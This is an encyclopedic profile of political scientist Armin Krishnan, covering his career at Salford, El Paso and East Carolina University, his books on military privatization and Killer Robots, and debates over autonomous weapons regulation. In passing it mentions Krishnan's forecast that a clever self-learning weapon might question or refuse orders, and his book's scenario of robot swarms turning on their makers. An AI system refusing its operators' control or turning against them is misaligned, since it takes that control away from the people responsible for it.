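# Armin Krishnan: Career and Work on Military Technology

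## Who is Armin Krishnan, and what posts has he held?

Armin Krishnan is a German-born political scientist who studies how technology and private business change war. He teaches at East Carolina University (ECU) in Greenville, North Carolina. His best-known book is probably *Killer Robots* (2009), one of the first on the law and ethics of weapons that pick their own targets. His later books cover targeted killing (a state's deliberate killing of a chosen person who is not in its custody), the military uses of neuroscience, covert action, and Havana syndrome, the unexplained symptoms that US diplomats and intelligence staff have reported since 2016.

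Krishnan also speaks and writes for audiences outside academia. In March 2019 he spoke by teleconference to a futures forum of the US Army's special operations command about the legality and ethics of autonomous weapons, according to East Carolina University's *Armin Krishnan*. Robohub's *Armin Krishnan* links to his article on robots, soldiers and cyborgs on a robotics news site. Local reporters consult him too. *THCAS Expert*, his entry in East Carolina University's directory of experts, lists news stories about the flying objects that US fighter jets shot down in early 2023 and the exchange of the basketball player Brittney Griner for the arms dealer Viktor Bout.

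### The field and its terms

Security studies is the branch of international relations that deals with organized violence, military conflict and how states try to stay safe. It took shape after the Second World War. Much of it concerns decisions leaders must make with poor information, and its theories are partly a way of coping with that. Krishnan's colleague Hanna Kassab has students argue the same problem from several theoretical positions, as he explains in East Carolina University's *Dr. Hanna Kassab on Security Studies, Critical Thinking, and Learning Through Simulation* (2026). Realists look at power and competition, liberals at institutions and cooperation, and constructivists at ideas, culture and identity.

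Krishnan's work covers the overlap between this field and the defense industry, and a few terms recur in it. A private military company is a firm that sells military services, such as repairing vehicles, training troops or providing armed guards for convoys. Military privatization is the transfer of work from armed forces or state arsenals to private companies, including private military companies. The Revolution in Military Affairs (RMA) is the idea that new technology, especially information technology, is transforming how wars are fought. Soviet officers developed early versions of it in the 1970s and 1980s, and in the United States it later became tied to plans to reorganize the armed forces.

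An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated it. A teleoperated weapon, such as the armed Predator drone, also has nobody on board, but a person controls the firing from a distance. A drone that flies on autopilot is still teleoperated if a crew on the ground has to launch the missile.

### Munich and Salford

Krishnan started out in political theory. According to his curriculum vitae, he earned a Magister Artium (an older German degree roughly equal to a master's) in political science, sociology and philosophy from the University of Munich in July 2001. He wrote his dissertation on the concept of the political in Carl Schmitt and Niklas Luhmann, and the examiners graded it "very good".

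Schmitt was a German constitutional lawyer who did his most influential work in the Weimar Republic. He held that all true politics rests on the distinction between friend and enemy, a view he first set out in 1927, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt*. Luhmann, a sociologist of a later generation, described modern society as a set of separate systems of communication, such as politics, law, the economy and science. Each runs by its own rules, and politics does not control the others. Military subjects appear among Krishnan's degrees only after he had moved to England, so it would be a guess to trace his career writing about war to Schmitt's theory of enemies.

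Krishnan moved to the University of Salford, next to Manchester, where he took an MA in intelligence and international relations in July 2004. In his dissertation, he asked whether private military companies could find a positive role in the world after the Cold War. He received his PhD from Salford in November 2006 with a thesis called *Military Privatization and the Revolution in Military Affairs*. His interest in robots grew out of this doctoral research.

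For most of this time, from September 2003 to September 2006, he was a graduate teaching assistant at Salford. He started ten months before he received his MA and finished two months before he received his doctorate. His undergraduate seminars were largely on history: contemporary military history, the Cold War, the Vietnam wars, and the history of intelligence services. He also taught contemporary intelligence studies to postgraduates. He has taught about intelligence ever since, more consistently than he has taught about robots.

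### Short contracts, two books and El Paso

After his doctorate, Krishnan held two short research jobs on subjects unrelated to war. From April to December 2007 he was a research associate at Salford's business school, working on a project about "eDiscrimination" in the north-west of England. From December 2008 to April 2009 he was a senior research associate at the National Centre for Research Methods at the University of Southampton, working on a project about interdisciplinarity in the social sciences. He wrote two working papers there, one on what academic disciplines are and one on strategies for working across them. He seems to have stayed interested in the subject, since in 2013 he published a reply to the philosopher Fred D'Agostino on disciplines and the growth of knowledge.

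Krishnan's first two books came out during gaps between his listed jobs. *War as Business*, on military contracting, appeared in 2008, a year for which he lists no post until December. *Killer Robots* appeared in July 2009, after his Southampton contract ended and before his next job started. He must have done much of the writing earlier, but it looks as if he built his reputation on military technology largely outside his paid posts.

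Krishnan's next post, from August 2009 to August 2013, was as a visiting assistant professor for security studies at the University of Texas at El Paso, in its program in intelligence and national security. *Ethics in the Age of AI* (2026), an interview feature on East Carolina University's blog, places him there when he published *Killer Robots*, but the book came out about a month before he started, at the end of his years in Britain.

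His years in the United States did bring it an audience. Within fourteen months of publication he had given three invited talks on military robots. In January 2010 he spoke at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's measurement laboratory, about the ethical dilemmas facing robot designers and soldiers. That September he spoke at Sweden's defence academy about robotics and nanotechnology as future problems for the UN convention on certain conventional weapons, and a few days later he spoke at an expert workshop on arms control for robots.

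At El Paso, he taught courses on the history of the US intelligence community, technical intelligence (gathered by satellites, sensors and intercepts), contemporary security studies, and transnational criminal organizations. This teaching led to his 2013 article in the *Journal of Strategic Security* on how to cover secret government technology in intelligence courses. Its title mentions "Area 51", the secret test site in Nevada.

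### East Carolina University

After four years in a temporary visiting post, Krishnan wanted a permanent one. He joined East Carolina in August 2013 as an assistant professor for security studies, but still had to earn tenure, a permanent appointment. On 1 October 2016 he became director of the Security Studies program.

His online CV lists a grant from August 2017 and describes a 2018 book as forthcoming, so it must date from between the two. It still lists him as an assistant professor. An older version of his East Carolina University faculty profile, *Dr. Armin Krishnan*, gives the same rank and lists the 2018 book as published. The grant, about $20,000 from the International Visegrad Fund, was for university teaching on the Visegrad countries of central Europe, and he held it with Magda Giurcanu.

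According to the ECU Board of Trustees' *Minutes* (2019), the trustees unanimously approved that year's candidates for tenure in academic affairs, including Krishnan, on 12 April 2019. The form attached to the minutes proposed both tenure and promotion to associate professor, effective 16 August 2019, and his department's personnel committee, his chair, the dean, the provost and the chancellor had all recommended it. So he became an associate professor in August 2019, six years after he arrived, and any page that calls him an assistant professor after that is out of date.

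The form's count of two books under scholarly work could mislead, because the CV lists five. The form probably covers only what he had published since coming to East Carolina. The CV lists two books, two chapters and four journal articles from after August 2013, the same numbers as the form.

### The Security Studies program

As director, Krishnan oversaw a bachelor's and a master's degree. The master's is the older of the two. In East Carolina University's *Curiosity as a Catalyst* (2026), Alethia Cook recalls that the university was still developing it when she arrived in 2007 to help design the courses. Cook has since directed the program and now chairs the political science department.

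The program's definition of security includes hurricanes and epidemics as well as armies and terrorists, and its classes come from fifteen disciplines in three of the university's colleges. According to a January 2025 brochure (East Carolina University, 2025), master's students need at least 36 credit hours. They all take courses on the foundations of the field, national security policy, intelligence, research methods and weapons of mass destruction, and do an internship. They also write a thesis or take two more courses, complete four courses in one area of emphasis, and take a comprehensive exam. The areas are international security, homeland security policy, environmental health and occupational safety, and science and technology security, which is open only to students with a technical first degree and is the only area not available by distance learning.

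Many of the students are soldiers serving at bases in North Carolina, according to East Carolina University's *Master of Science in Security Studies*. The university can waive the internship for students who already work in security. Other students have interned at the State Department, the National Security Agency and the state's bureau of investigation.

ECU launched the online bachelor's degree in 2025 with Project Kittyhawk, a nonprofit that helps universities in the North Carolina system build online programs. Krishnan wanted to take part because he thought the university needed more online teaching. He was one of several people behind the degree, including Cook, and he developed several of the courses. The degree is for working adults who already have at least 24 hours of college credit. They can study on their own schedule and need 120 credits in all, including 42 in the security studies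 core. East Carolina University's *Bachelor of Science in Security Studies* also requires a minor in criminal justice, sociology, or human development and family science.

Some of the teaching uses simulations. Kassab built one about intercepted nuclear weapons, involving North Korea, Iran and several other countries. Each student represents an actor, issues public statements on a discussion board and bargains in private messages, but never finds out for certain what has happened.

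Krishnan stepped down as director in 2025 to concentrate on research on topics including Havana syndrome and US policy in the Middle East. The January brochure still names him as director, so he probably held the post for at least eight years. His newer East Carolina University profile, *Dr. Armin Krishnan*, dates his directorship from 2016 to 2025, but the university's list of experts, *Armin Krishnan*, still has him in the job. The profile matches what he told the university in 2026, so it is the more reliable source.

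He remains an associate professor and teaches security studies, international relations, American foreign policy and intelligence studies. His profile links to two graduate syllabi, one on American foreign relations and the other on covert action and hybrid warfare (the mixing of open force with means such as propaganda, cyberattacks and proxy fighters). At East Carolina he has also taught intelligence analysis, cyber warfare, statecraft and introductory undergraduate courses.

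### Students and AI

In the 2026 interview, Krishnan also talked about students who use AI to do their work. He most wants them to learn sound decision-making, both logical and ethical, and he thinks this skill matters more now because AI is a tempting shortcut. AI is often wrong, he said, and "if you can't do the reasoning yourself, you will often be wrong." He sees writing as the remedy, and told the university, "Before you write something down, you don't really understand it." Students in his courses write intelligence analyses that apply the methods from class to real problems.

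His colleague Robert Nalbandov, who coordinates the online bachelor's degree, is more relaxed about the technology. In East Carolina University's *Dr. Robert Nalbandov* (2026), he calls it "nothing but the tool" and describes it as both a risk and an opportunity for graduates. But he takes much the same approach in the classroom, putting less weight on recall and more on analysis.

Both men were speaking in articles meant to attract students, and Krishnan based his view on his experience as a teacher, not on a study. One of his two reasons, that AI is often wrong, becomes weaker as the tools improve. His other reason, about writing, does not depend on how good the tools are, because a student who hands in a faultless analysis written by a machine has still not practised making one and, on Krishnan's account, has not understood it either.

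## How did research on military contractors lead him to robots?

Krishnan said in a 2010 interview that he became interested in military robots "more by accident than by design". He had specialized in political philosophy, and private companies in war caught his attention because they seemed to weaken the state's monopoly on force by taking over military work. A modern state claims to be the only body that may legitimately use force on its territory, and it tries to suppress unauthorized violence beyond its borders.

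But the American political scientist Peter W. Singer had already published a book on private military companies, *Corporate Warriors*, in 2003. Krishnan thought it was excellent, so he needed a slightly different topic for his doctorate. He eventually chose to study the established defense industry and how its firms were turning from manufacturers into sellers of services.

Singer had also written about technical contractors. In a paper called *Corporate Warriors*, he likened the rise of private military companies to the wider economy's move from manufacturing to services. In an article of the same name (2001), he gave the example of contractors running computer systems at Cheyenne Mountain, the Colorado base from which the US military watches for missile attacks. But Singer was writing about a new kind of firm, and some of these firms sold combat services. Erbel (2017), in *The Underlying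 Causes of Military Outsourcing in the USA and UK*, complains that Singer drew his main worries from combat companies, which flourished only briefly in the 1990s, even though he knew how important logistics was. Krishnan had little interest in combat companies. He thought that mercenaries had been marginal for most of military history and that most contractors were there to keep the technology working.

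### The argument of the thesis and the book

His thesis, *Military privatisation and the revolution in military affairs* (2006), covers both the sale of military assets and the outsourcing of services. Krishnan argues that weapons, sensors and communications have become so complex in the information age that armed forces no longer have the skills or the money to do all the work this equipment requires, including research, training and support during operations. So they rely on private companies to maintain, manage and sometimes even operate it.

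An army can train its own mechanics to repair trucks, but it will find it much harder to train and keep people who can update a radar's software, especially if only the manufacturer fully understands the code. On this view, a government may come to depend on contractors without ever deciding that private companies do the job better.

Krishnan developed the argument in *War as Business* (2008), which covers the United States and Europe. Three of its eight chapters each cover one type of service: research and information technology; modelling, simulation and wargaming; and operational support. The book has no separate chapter on armed guards, the contractors then in the news because of Iraq.

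The book's best-developed case is the defense industry, which Dufour (2009) retraces in *Armin Krishnan, War as Business*, a review in *Études internationales*. When the Cold War ended, NATO's purpose became unclear and arms makers' profits were in serious danger. The industry shrank, and then the remaining firms merged. They exported more and spread their business across borders. They also moved from manufacturing into services, somewhat later than the rest of the American economy. Krishnan called the new commercial culture a "Revolution in (Military) Business Affairs", a play on the Revolution in Military Affairs (RMA). The RMA came at a convenient time for these companies, since armed forces that wanted networks and precision weapons would also need someone to maintain them. Dufour notes that Krishnan showed that the RMA coincided with the industry's recovery but was careful not to insist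 that it caused the recovery.

Armed forces seem to buy services because they lack the skills, while companies seem to sell them because they lost hardware orders when demand fell after the Cold War. Krishnan's account therefore already includes the post-Cold War cuts that other scholars offer as a rival explanation.

Near the end of the book, Krishnan returns to the worry about the state in a different form. A government can keep its legal monopoly of force and still lose control of the knowledge it needs to use that force. He also asked what contractors in a war zone do to the chain of command, how the law applies to them, and whether armies should run wars by the standards of industrial efficiency. He had been working on these questions since at least May 2006, when he gave a paper at Salford on what privatization, globalization and the RMA meant for sovereignty. In June he gave a paper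 in Manchester on "military globalisation", which became the subject of the book's seventh chapter.

He had brought privatization and technology together even earlier, in a 2005 Salford working paper called "The Future of the Military Profession", whose subtitle refers to their impact on "the identity of the armed forces". The worry behind this debate is that soldiers lose what sets them apart when civilians do much of the same work. Erbel thinks outsourcing should make soldiers more distinct from civilians, because an army that hands over its kitchens and engineering can concentrate on combat, which in his view only regular soldiers do. His argument works well for kitchens, but less well for the cases that interested Krishnan, where an operation might fail without the contractor. Erbel accepts that contractors now take part in work short of combat that can be critical to a mission.

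### How reviewers received *War as Business*

Dufour praised the book's evidence, which is hard to get in this field. He thought the theory was weaker, and he found the central claim, that complexity causes privatization, less convincing than the history of the industry. His criticism seems fair, because weapons becoming more complex while outsourcing grew does not show that one caused the other, especially in a decade when budgets, politics and the number of military operations were also changing.

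Professional Security Magazine's review, *War As Business* (2012), called the book "high-powered" but said Krishnan had rather overlooked politics. It gave two reasons for using contractors that don't have much to do with complicated technology: a government can keep its own soldiers' casualties down by paying contractors to guard embassies, convoys and airports, and aid charities and oil firms in places like Iraq often have to hire private security because there are not enough friendly troops to protect them.

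The publisher's page for Krishnan's *War as Business* quotes warmer comments. The *USI Journal*'s reviewer found the book "very well researched" and recommended it to people thinking of using more contractors. John Keiger called it "required reading", and Christopher Spearin of the Canadian Forces College liked its attention to technology and research at a time when most people were looking at armed contractors. Dufour's review is better evidence of how scholars received the book, because publishers choose such quotations to sell books and Keiger worked at Salford, where Krishnan had just earned his doctorate.

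### Does technology explain military outsourcing?

The usual alternative to Krishnan's explanation is simpler, namely that contractors fill the gap left by smaller forces, whether or not the work is technical. Dunn, in *Contractors on the 21st Century Battlefield*, argues that victory in the Cold War brought smaller budgets and forces just as the pace of operations rose sharply, and that governments also favored outsourcing as a policy. According to the publisher's summary of *Contractors and War*, US forces are a third smaller than they were in the Cold War, but the government expects at least as much of them.

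Figures from Iraq fit this better than they fit Krishnan's theory. Calcara (2022), in *Contractors or Robots*, reports that 65.3% of contractor personnel there worked in base support and only 12.2% in security. Krishnan was right that contractors mostly do not fight. But base support is largely meals, laundry and housing, and armies do not hire contractors for that work because military technology has become too complicated. Even if all the remaining contractors had been technicians, they would have made up less than a quarter of the total. Headcounts probably understate how much armies depend on technical contractors, however, because a handful of engineers can matter more than hundreds of kitchen staff if aircraft cannot fly without them.

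Krishnan's claim that contractors even operate equipment also needs qualifying. In Britain, contracting has left the operation of weapons and platforms in front-line commands largely untouched, according to *Contractorisation of UK Defence*, a paper from the London defense institute RUSI. His claim is easier to believe for networks, which it also covered.

Free-market policy explains differences in military outsourcing between countries better than technology does. Britain reformed its defense sector in the 1980s along the lines of its other public services, and came to rely on companies for procurement, services and logistics. France and Germany have been less willing to outsource military work, which Calcara links to their different traditions of civil-military relations. Both countries have modern armed forces with complex weapons, so if complexity were the main cause, one would expect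 them to outsource more, as Britain does.

Another motive is the political one that the magazine reviewer raised. Aftergood (2019) quotes a Pentagon manual in which the US military more or less admits to it. According to the manual, using contractors in place of US forces can reduce the military's visible presence in an area and improve "domestic US political support or buy-in". The military also expects every major operation to involve significant contracted support.

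Erbel's history is hard to reconcile with several of these explanations. He traces the present wave of outsourcing in Britain and the United States to the 1950s, long before the post-Cold War cuts or the market reforms of the 1980s. Both countries took on worldwide commitments and wanted to fight in a particular way, which for the United States meant with superior technology. This required more people, equipment and training than they could afford, and they repeatedly turned to companies to make up the difference. In his account, technology is one of the things that make a country's ambitions expensive. The early date is a weaker objection to Krishnan's theory than to the budget-cut theory, because weapons were already becoming more complex during the Cold War.

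The political scientist Andreas Kruck, whose theory Erbel discusses, sensibly uses different factors to explain different aspects of outsourcing. Ideas best explain broad trends across many countries. The wish to limit political damage, for instance by moving risk from soldiers to contractors, varies more from one country to another. Dependence on outside skills and resources best explains why an armed force outsources a specific capability. Krishnan's theory works well for that last question, and can explain why an air force needs the manufacturer's engineers to keep a plane flying and would struggle to take the work back. But it doesn't explain military outsourcing in general, because most contractors in Iraq were doing jobs that armies had managed for themselves for centuries.

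### From contractors to robots

While researching privatization, Krishnan noticed that automation was one of the biggest trends in the defense sector. Many projects begun in the late 1990s, especially in aerospace, aimed to develop systems that would need a smaller crew or none. After the invasion of Afghanistan in late 2001, the US military began to use many more robots.

Around 2005, Krishnan was still very skeptical about both military robots and the RMA. He knew that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had tried to build a robot army in the 1980s and that very little had come of it. Western armies were mostly facing guerrillas and terrorists inside other countries, and he could not see how robots would help much.

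He changed his mind and concluded that armies would eventually adopt robots. He had not decided that robots worked against guerrillas, but he came to think that their usefulness in current wars sometimes did not matter. He argued that new technology is so attractive that armed forces can ignore doubts about its value, and that they will eventually find a purpose for a new weapon. Robots had also proved themselves in other industries, and he thought nobody could hold armies at a lower technical level than the rest of society.

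This prediction is hard to disprove because he set no date for it. DARPA's failure also shows that enthusiasm cannot make up for machines that do not work. But the prediction has held up fairly well. Calcara cites a 2017 review in which the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted 49 deployed weapon systems able to engage targets without a human operator.

Robots and contractors may not continue to spread together. In Krishnan's research, complicated technology led to both, and the defense industry stood to gain from both. Calcara agrees that complex systems create work for contractors, but he notes that automation may also replace them in some support jobs. Much of the new technology also comes from outside the arms industry. According to Calcara, Amazon alone spends more on research and development than all the world's aerospace and defense companies combined. Automation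 may therefore threaten the firms at the center of *War as Business* more than a reader of the book would expect.

Krishnan gave a much shorter account of his path to robots when East Carolina University interviewed him in 2026. He said that *Killer Robots* "grew out of my PhD research on the military-industrial complex", meaning the close ties between armed forces and the companies that supply them. He had seen software and services become more important in the industry, and then he came across the idea of unmanned platforms. This agrees with his 2010 account but leaves out political philosophy, Singer's book and his own doubts. The 2010 account is the better guide because it is more detailed and he gave it only a year after *Killer Robots* appeared.

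The 2010 version is also the only one in which he explained why the subject was worth a book. Precision weapons had already moved soldiers far from danger, and robots might remove the danger to them altogether. Keeping one's own soldiers alive, the motive that the magazine reviewer had missed in *War as Business*, was now at the center of his work. He asked what could justify killing people if one's own side risked and sacrificed nothing. Fighting this way might be far more humane, or it might be war's "ultimate perversion". Krishnan wrote *Killer Robots* after thinking about this for some time, and a year after it came out he said that he still had no final answer. He suggested that it might depend on what society decided to do with the technology.

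## What does he argue about autonomous weapons?

Krishnan's *Killer Robots* (2009) has six chapters. It begins with the history of military robots, including German and Japanese experiments in the Second World War. It then discusses artificial intelligence and how war may change as people make fewer of the decisions, followed by a chapter each on law and ethics. The last chapter covers arms control and "dangerous futures", including swarms of robots that turn on their makers and wars between microscopic machines.

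The book starts from the idea that modern societies no longer accept heavy losses among their own soldiers. Robots also don't need salaries, so he expected armies that used them widely to save a lot of money. He thought armies would get such weapons sooner or later, so he saw the useful question as which rules should govern them. He returned to that question in the 2010 interview and in a 2013 essay.

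### Are they legal?

Krishnan thinks autonomous weapons are not illegal in themselves. The laws of war require armed forces to attack only legitimate targets, protect civilians and use force proportionately. In 2010 he accepted that existing machines could not generally tell legitimate targets from illegitimate ones, but he argued that an army could still use a crude machine where there were no civilians, and that the machines would improve. He thought it absurd to demand perfect accuracy when bad human decisions and legal weapons had killed so many civilians in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. Lawyers would therefore have to judge each use by its circumstances, as they would with a rifle.

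The analyst David Isenberg disagreed, arguing that customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow as binding, already requires a human "in the loop". Krishnan replied that states have long used weapons that trigger themselves, such as sea mines, and nobody has treated that as a war crime in itself. He also doubted that the phrase "in the loop" meant much, because as one operator takes charge of more robots, the machines will make most decisions and the operator will step in only when something goes wrong.

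His point about operators is good, but it concerns how to word a rule rather than whether to have one. The comparison with mines can support an argument for a rule as well as against one, because most states have banned anti-personnel mines by treaty.

### Responsibility and conscience

Krishnan thought legal responsibility was manageable. The armed forces would write rules for using each weapon, and the manufacturer would specify its exact limits. If something went wrong, investigators would check whether the commander had followed the rules and whether the weapon had worked as guaranteed. The commander and the manufacturer could share the liability. He thought a government would be grossly negligent to deploy a weapon whose behavior nobody could predict.

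Krishnan's scheme covers harm caused by a reckless commander or a faulty sensor. It works less well when the commander follows every rule and the machine meets its specification but still kills a family in a car, because it may then leave nobody at fault.

Moral responsibility worried him more. He argued that soldiers who deploy an autonomous weapon become managers of violence, and because the weapon acts on its own, they find it hard to feel responsible for the deaths. Even if the machine kills only enemy fighters, the result can look like a massacre when the other side risks nothing. He admitted that the laws of war do not require fairness and that commanders don't want a fair fight. But he thought most people find killing very hard, and that it would be better if they continued to. Without guilt, soldiers might kill more people, even if all of them were lawful targets.

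Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, was more hopeful in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, which also came out in 2009. He was trying to build robots that obey the laws of war and behave more ethically than human soldiers, though he said it was too early to tell whether he would succeed. Krishnan did not deny that programmed rules might work, but he objected that such a robot "conscience" is only a set of rules and cannot replace compassion or the ability to feel guilty. He mentioned the argument that nuclear bombers should keep their crews because people, unlike an algorithm, will be very reluctant to pull the trigger.

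Arkin's robot would improve on soldiers who shoot when the law forbids it, but Krishnan worried about losing soldiers who hold back when the law would let them shoot. A perfectly lawful robot would replace both. That might be an improvement at a checkpoint with frightened young troops, but it looks terrible with nuclear weapons.

### Three kinds of autonomy

In his May 2013 essay *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Future of War*, written for the website E-International Relations, Krishnan sorted weapons by how autonomous they are.

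- **A preselected target.** A cruise missile follows a programmed course to a target that a person has chosen. Under the usual definition this is not an autonomous weapon at all, because the missile does not select the target, but Krishnan calls it the oldest one.
- **Fixed rules.** Programmers set conditions and the machine attacks whatever meets them. An air defense system, for example, might fire only at objects with certain features inside a certain area.
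- **Self-learning.** The machine keeps changing its behavior through trial and error. An example would be a drone that invents new tactics after each failed attack.

Krishnan expected armies to avoid self-learning weapons, because engineers could not foresee how the weapons would develop and a clever enough machine might question or refuse orders. Weapons with fixed rules, which he called dumb robots, are predictable and can obey the laws of war, but an enemy who works out the rules can beat them. He therefore thought they were mainly good for defense. For attack, he expected armies to prefer weapons with preselected targets, such as a tiny drone that finds one person by facial recognition. He also expected people and robots to work in teams, and wrote that the F-22 fighter could control up to 40 drones flying ahead of it.

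His scheme has no obvious place for a method that has since become common, in which engineers train a program to recognize objects from many examples and then freeze it before use. Nobody writes the program's rules, but it also doesn't keep learning in the field. An army can test it beforehand, which removes some of his reason for expecting armies to avoid it. It can still fail unpredictably when a scene looks unlike anything in its training.

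### What he would restrict

Krishnan's first demand was to keep autonomous weapons in purely defensive roles, such as guarding closed areas, where they are unlikely to harm civilians. He also wanted to keep them from authoritarian governments, terrorists and private military companies. He suggested export controls on military robots to keep them from such governments. Makers of civilian robots would have to build in limits so that nobody could easily turn their products into weapons. He wanted caps on the number of offensive unmanned weapons that major powers could hold, though he did not think this was urgent in 2010. He also wanted to keep superintelligent computers from controlling weapons and to prevent "doomsday systems" that retaliate automatically against any attack.

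The book also proposes that an autonomous weapon attack only inside a "kill box", an area that reconnaissance has shown to contain only military targets. The weapon would have limited range and firepower, and a safety switch would disable it after a set time or if it permanently lost contact. States would ban software that evolves or teaches itself.

The kill box is less safe than it sounds because refugees can walk into it after the reconnaissance. If someone has to watch it constantly, the army loses much of the advantage of using an autonomous weapon.

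Another idea, from John Canning, was to let machines attack weapons rather than the people carrying them. He also proposed a setting that would make the machine call a human operator before using lethal force. Krishnan acknowledged in 2010 that Canning was not entirely happy with how *Killer Robots* presented his argument, and promised to be more careful. Krishnan agreed with the aim and saw no legal problem if a machine could reliably identify a tank. But destroying a tank takes a lot of firepower, which puts bystanders at risk, and the West's opponents in Iraq and Afghanistan mostly used civilian cars and trucks. He opposed using autonomous weapons among civilians, even nonlethal ones, because a robot could hardly tell which people were a threat.

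### Could a ban work?

Others were beginning to argue for a ban when the book came out. In September 2009 the roboticist Noel Sharkey and three colleagues founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), whose *Mission Statement* (2009) proposed discussing a prohibition on developing, deploying or using armed autonomous systems. Sharkey argued that, for the foreseeable future, no robot would be able to distinguish civilians from combatants or judge proportionality. Human Rights Watch (2016) also called for a ban before such weapons spread, and defined them as weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control over individual attacks.

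Krishnan's hope that the technology will improve addresses Sharkey's point about what robots can do, but not the committee's other argument, that machines should not be allowed to decide to kill people, however accurate they become.

Krishnan himself argued against a complete ban because he thought the weapons were too promising for capable states, above all the United States, to give up. He compared them with nuclear weapons, which many scientists and philosophers wanted to abolish in the 1940s and 1950s while the emerging nuclear powers refused. Mines are a more encouraging precedent, since most states have joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, although the United States, Russia and China have not. But fear of Russia, the kind of pressure Krishnan had in mind, has recently led Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states to leave the treaty.

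His other objection was that nobody could check compliance. If a treaty allowed teleoperated weapons but banned autonomous ones, an inspector could not tell from the outside which kind a Predator drone was, because a software update could let the same aircraft choose and attack targets by itself. The inspector would have to read the source code, and Krishnan thought no state would open secret military technology to foreign inspectors. Even if one did, it could install different software the next day. He pointed to the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which had no on-site inspections and which the Soviet Union violated on a massive scale.

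He thought the most promising option was to cap the number of all military robots of a certain size, whether teleoperated or autonomous, because inspectors can count aircraft without reading their code. But states would still have to agree on what a military robot is. A broad definition would include cruise missiles, which states already own and won't want to give up, while a narrow one would let them build weapons that fall just outside it. Separate treaties for each type, such as aircraft or ground vehicles, would avoid the need for a general definition but take even longer to negotiate.

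The difficulty of verification is a weaker argument against a ban than Krishnan claimed. His own proposal to outlaw self-learning software would require inspectors to look at the same secret code. States also accept other laws of war that outsiders can only check afterwards, such as the rule against using incendiary weapons on civilians. One of the committee's founders later suggested that states record all sensor and control data around every attack and give it to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). A government could refuse or falsify the records, but it would have to do so repeatedly. The records would help less with the overloaded operator Krishnan describes, who might approve every strike without really deciding.

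Krishnan was also among the individuals who endorsed the Berlin Statement, which a majority of participants at an expert workshop adopted in October 2010. According to ICRAC, the statement demanded a ban on the further development, acquisition, deployment and use of armed autonomous robot weapons, and called human control a "verifiable and enforceable" measure. This seems inconsistent with the book, but he may have thought a ban was right but unlikely, and the statement allowed exceptions where automation was already customary. It also called for limits on the number, range and payload of teleoperated weapons, which is close to what he wanted.

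Krishnan's articles point more towards regulation than prohibition. He published "Automating War: The Need for Regulation" in *Contemporary Security Policy* in 2009 and a law journal article on unmanned vehicles and "the Challenge for Arms Control" in 2011.

### The danger from governments

By 2013 Krishnan was most worried about how the people in charge of autonomous weapons might use them. In the E-IR essay he argued that this danger got too little attention, while people worried too much about machines turning evil, an idea he blamed on films like *Terminator*. He warned that a government facing defeat might remove the ethical safeguards from its robots. A criminal government might use them against its own population, with police drones that watch citizens all day and attack anyone on a list. Robots could also make genocide faster and larger, because they would lack soldiers' usual reluctance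 to massacre people.

Krishnan probably overrates people's reluctance to kill. He wrote that only a very small number of psychopaths and sociopaths can become highly effective killers, yet in Rwanda in 1994 large numbers of ordinary people took part in the killing. But his argument does not depend on most people being reluctant to kill. A dictator who relies on soldiers has to keep thousands of them loyal, and some may refuse to fire on a crowd. With enough reliable robots, he would need far fewer people. This is a stronger argument for limits than Krishnan's 2010 worry about unfair fights, since it holds even if the machines work perfectly.

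### How reviewers received the book

A reviewer in a Central European journal liked the book's history and wide range of sources, and thought Krishnan's own uncertainty was at the core of the book. Krishnan describes robots that could make war less deadly and perhaps even bring world peace, then warns that they might destroy life on Earth. The reviewer's remark is fair, though Krishnan's ambivalence is easier to understand after reading the 2013 essay, where he argues that the outcome depends mostly on who controls the weapons.

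Lawyers also wrote about Krishnan's book. *Marten Zwanenburg on Killer Robots* (Zwanenburg, 2010) is a review of it for a human rights journal, and *Post-Human Humanitarian Law* (Kanwar, 2011) discusses it with books by Arkin, Singer and the legal scholar William Boothby. Kanwar thought the real legal concern was the gradual removal of humans from the battlefield rather than the arrival of robots. Krishnan's worst case was similarly a war in which people are present only as targets and victims.

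In comments on the publisher's page, the academic library review magazine *Choice* rated Krishnan's book "highly recommended" and suggested it for engineering ethics courses. The *Australian Defence Force Journal* recommended it as a textbook for people entering the field.

### How his forecasts have held up

In 2010 Krishnan called robotic terrorism a hypothetical threat. He knew the idea was old, since the Red Army Faction, a West German terrorist group, had apparently planned to kill a politician with an explosive model aircraft in 1977. But he thought terrorists were conservative and would keep using methods that worked. Within about six years Islamic State was attacking troops in Iraq with small commercial drones. Its fighters flew them by remote control, which he had said was possible, so he was mainly wrong about how soon terrorists would find such attacks worthwhile.

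He also expected radio jammers to be an effective defense. Jammers stop many drones, but both sides in Ukraine have responded with drones controlled through fiber-optic cables. Both have also added software that guides a drone to its target after it loses the signal, so jamming has led to more autonomous weapons.

His view of future wars has held up less well. He thought wars between major powers had become far less likely, and that the ideal target for an autonomous weapon, an armored column crossing empty country, belonged to the 1980s. In February 2022 Russia sent armored columns towards Kyiv. Computer Weekly cites Uppsala University figures that put armed conflict worldwide near late Cold War levels. This matters because he expected highly autonomous weapons to be useful only in high-intensity wars. He had speculated that states might keep them as a deterrent while a taboo developed against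 using them.

The 2013 warning about police is harder to judge. In July 2016, police in Dallas killed a suspected gunman by detonating explosives on a bomb disposal robot, according to *Killer Instinct*, a note in the *Texas Law Review*. The case does not confirm Krishnan's warning, because an officer controlled the robot remotely and the police were ending a shootout, not repressing the public. More recently, Human Rights Watch has also warned that autonomous weapons are likely to reach law enforcement.

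### Where the UN talks stand

Governments discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In October 2026, Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru proposed that they negotiate a draft protocol by 2028, with fifteen days of talks in each of the next two years. Seven countries had wanted a draft in 2027. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject in October 2026.

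A treaty had wide support when the convention's review conference met in November. Halfway through the meeting, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement of 18 November, the ICRC warned states to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

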